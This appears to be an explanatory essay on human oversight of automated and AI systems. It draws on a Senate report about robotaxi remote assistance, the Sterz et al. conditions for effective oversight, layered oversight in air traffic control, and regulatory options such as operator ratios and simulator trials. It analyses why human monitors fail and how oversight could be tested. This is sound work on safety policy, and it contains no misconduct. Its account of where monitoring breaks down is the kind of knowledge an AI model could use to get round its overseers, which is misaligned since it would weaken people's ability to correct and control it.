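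The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office in March 2026, is based on inquiries to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the vehicles.

Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate how busy the staff are. Waymo, for example, has disclosed that it has about 43 vehicles per assistant. If each request takes 30 seconds and every vehicle sends one an hour, an assistant is busy 36 percent of the time. At two requests per vehicle per hour, that rises to 72 percent, just above the 70 percent at which performance tends to suffer. The report itself doesn't give the number of vehicles per operator for any company.

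Aurora and Tesla also gave no figures for latency, the delay in communication between vehicle and operator. The other companies' one-way averages ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those overseas.

These delays matter most when someone drives the vehicle remotely. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and Tesla lets its remote staff drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. When an operator only advises a stationary vehicle, the time they take to work out what is happening probably matters more.

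About half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, where they need a local driver's license but not an American one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this an unprecedented safety risk. The companies replied that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The report doesn't establish whether that assistant had an American license, so the case is better evidence against the companies' assurance than for requiring an American license.

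The report argues for regulation and interprets the companies' silence unfavorably. The companies may have commercial reasons for their silence, but a regulator who wanted to limit the number of vehicles per operator would first need the figure that all seven withheld.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who come from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They conclude that a person can do this effectively only if four conditions hold:

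| Condition | What it means | The factory's operator in a power failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Can shut down line B within six minutes, without a manager's signature |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Knows that line B needs cooling and that the cooling has stopped |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out | Is awake and attentive after two quiet years |
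| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | Doesn't keep line B running to protect a bonus |

Epistemic access requires an operator to know both how the systems depend on each other and what state they are in. FirstEnergy's operators lacked this access in Ohio in 2003. In the last seconds of the Iberian blackout, operators lacked causal power, the ability to change the outcome, and no training in the dependencies could have given it to them.

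An operator can lack self-control, in this sense, without being careless. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, and they judge such oversight ineffective. On that view, the factory can't meet the condition by telling its operator to concentrate.

Measures meant to strengthen one condition can weaken another. Operators may pay closer attention if they have to justify each decision, but if they must file a report after every override, they may leave a doubtful setting in place because that needs no explanation. A second job can also interfere with oversight, as when the same person is responsible for safety and for the number of packs produced.

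Sterz and colleagues require all of the first three conditions for moral responsibility. If nobody told the operator that line B now has its own cooling unit, the operator isn't morally responsible for shutting the line down needlessly, even if the job description assigns that responsibility. Naming someone as responsible therefore doesn't make them morally responsible, though legal responsibility may differ.

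The conditions do not specify how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because this depends on the situation. They come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues say researchers still have to establish how some measures affect each condition. In the factory, though, "sufficient" could mean concretely that the operator knows enough to save line B in six minutes.

### Who else has to watch

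An operator on shift can't supply all of this alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes at least three layers of oversight, which differ in what people look at and what they can change:

- In the real-time layer, people watch the system as it runs and correct or stop it. In the factory, this is the operator's job.
- In the systemic layer, people look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system, the training or the organization. An engineer might notice that the reserve pump starts more often each month and have the main pump repaired.
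- In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. A safety officer might find that nobody has held a drill since line B got its new cooling unit, and require one.

The layers suggest that the operator on shift should be mainly responsible for maintaining state knowledge. Structural knowledge has to come partly from the systemic layer, because the engineers who connect line B to the network know about the new arrow before any operator could discover it. Those engineers also have to tell the operators about it.

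According to the paper, the monitoring layer requires people to have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. The intervention layer requires that they be able to act and that a suitable action be available. In the factory's power failure, the operator who didn't know the arrow P→N had the information and noticed it but did not interpret it correctly, so a louder alarm would not have helped.

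The paper applies its framework to air traffic control, where one person's decisions directly affect another's work. Each controller handles a sector of airspace and hands aircraft over to controllers in neighboring sectors. Supervisors watch traffic across several sectors, so they can see a surge that affects several controllers at once. They can adjust how much each controller oversees by merging quiet sectors or splitting busy ones. According to the paper, this arrangement could fail if the division of responsibilities between controller and supervisor is unclear.

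Teams of the paper's contributors filled in its template for four uses of AI, including this one, and found that this exposed gaps in the plans. They did not test whether organizations that use the template have fewer accidents. According to the paper, real-time oversight may also be infeasible for systems made up of many AI agents, and such systems may need built-in limits before they are deployed.

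### Are oversight rules asking too much?

Ben Green (2022) objected that such rules assign people a task they may be unable to do. According to Sterz and colleagues, he examined 41 policy documents and found too little evidence that human oversight reliably improves a system's decisions. People accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. A rule that requires oversight can then make matters worse, because it makes a flawed system look safe and so helps to justify its use. Sterz and colleagues add a version of Bainbridge's irony, in which experts have to catch the mistakes of an AI that is meant to outperform them.

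The objection is especially serious when intervention is rare, because until the power fails, an operator who could not handle a power failure looks the same as one who could. If the operator then makes a mistake, the company can blame them, even if it never gave them the knowledge or time to do better.

However, Green was writing about government algorithms, which may assess people one at a time and whose errors can stay hidden. A stopped production line is easier to notice. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which people did catch a system's errors, so the evidence doesn't show that oversight always fails, but it does give regulators a reason to ask for proof that oversight works before they rely on it.

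One reply to Green is to redesign the task. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a computer produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95 percent. The computer acts on the answer if the set has only one, and a person chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, this led to more accurate decisions than having the person choose from all possible answers. It also gives the person real decisions to make, and the benefits of more transparent automation were clearest when people had such decisions. But the calculated probability is reliable only if new cases resemble earlier ones, and the factory's rare failures may not.

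In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) considered redesign from the worker's point of view. In four workshops, specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 test answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the system reached its decisions, contribute meaningfully to the work, and have contact with colleagues.

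Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on job satisfaction into twelve recommendations for the design of oversight displays. The participants made paper models, so the workshops show what people wanted but not whether the displays would help them catch more errors. Graders also have a constant stream of work and too much to check, so the recommendations may need changes for a job in which almost nothing happens.

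Another reply is to spread the task over several people, as the three layers do. This helps if they have different information or powers, but it can also lead each person to rely on the others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* reports this risk in its example of a hiring system, between two people who had both been formally assigned to oversight. In the factory, the operator and the engineer might each assume that the other is watching the reserve pump.

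The remaining reply is to require institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before policy relies on them to do so. Green himself proposed this remedy, according to Sterz and colleagues.

### A ratio, a qualification or a trial

Regulators could turn these ideas into different kinds of rules:

| Rule | What an inspector can check | What it could miss in the factory |
|---|---|---|
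| Fixed ratio | Number of systems per operator | How the systems depend on one another |
| Required competence | Certificates and training records | Whether the operator's knowledge is still correct, and what state the systems are in |
| Demonstrated performance | Results of trials with realistic faults | Faults that nobody included, and changes since the trial |

A fixed ratio is the easiest rule to enforce, and it limits how many systems a company can assign to one operator. But it treats six linked systems like six independent ones. A company could also satisfy the ratio by connecting its six controllers to one program and declaring them a single system, which wouldn't make the operator's work easier.

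Article 26 and the German ordinance rely on competence, which ensures that operators have learned the basics. An examiner could test their structural knowledge by asking them to draw the arrows. But a certificate doesn't show that an operator understands a cooling unit installed after the exam. A driving test covers even less of what a remote operator needs, because candidates don't have to explain why 40 cars have stopped.

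A simulator trial is the closest test of whether people can oversee the system effectively, as the law requires. NuScale's staffing trials are a precedent. For a failure that each of the factory's operators would face about once in ten years, a simulator is also the only practical way to collect enough evidence.

If an operator handles a share p of such failures correctly, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. An operator who is 90 percent reliable has about a 4.7 percent chance of succeeding in all of 29 trials, which is below 5 percent, so one who does succeed in all 29 is very likely to be more reliable than that. At half an hour each, the trials would take about two working days, whereas it would take some 290 years for 29 real power failures to occur. Showing more than 99 percent reliability by the same standard would require 299 successes in a row and about 19 working days.

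These numbers assume that the trials resemble real failures. An operator in a simulator expects trouble, so some faults should come without warning during a long, quiet session. The causes should also vary, or 29 successes may show only that the operator memorized a response. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that legal requirements for oversight are hard to translate into measurable criteria, and that standard tests may not cover the whole organization. A factory can precisely define some criteria, such as shutting down line B before it overheats, but it is harder to define when an operator should distrust a display.

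For an operator who rarely intervenes, a regulator would do best to require basic competence and then use the trial to set how many systems the operator may supervise. The factory could add systems one at a time and stop before the operator began to miss deadlines in scenarios with a common cause. Whenever engineers changed a dependency, the factory would have to repeat the affected scenarios. A factory whose equipment changes once a year could manage this, but it would be unmanageable for AI agents whose dependencies change every hour.
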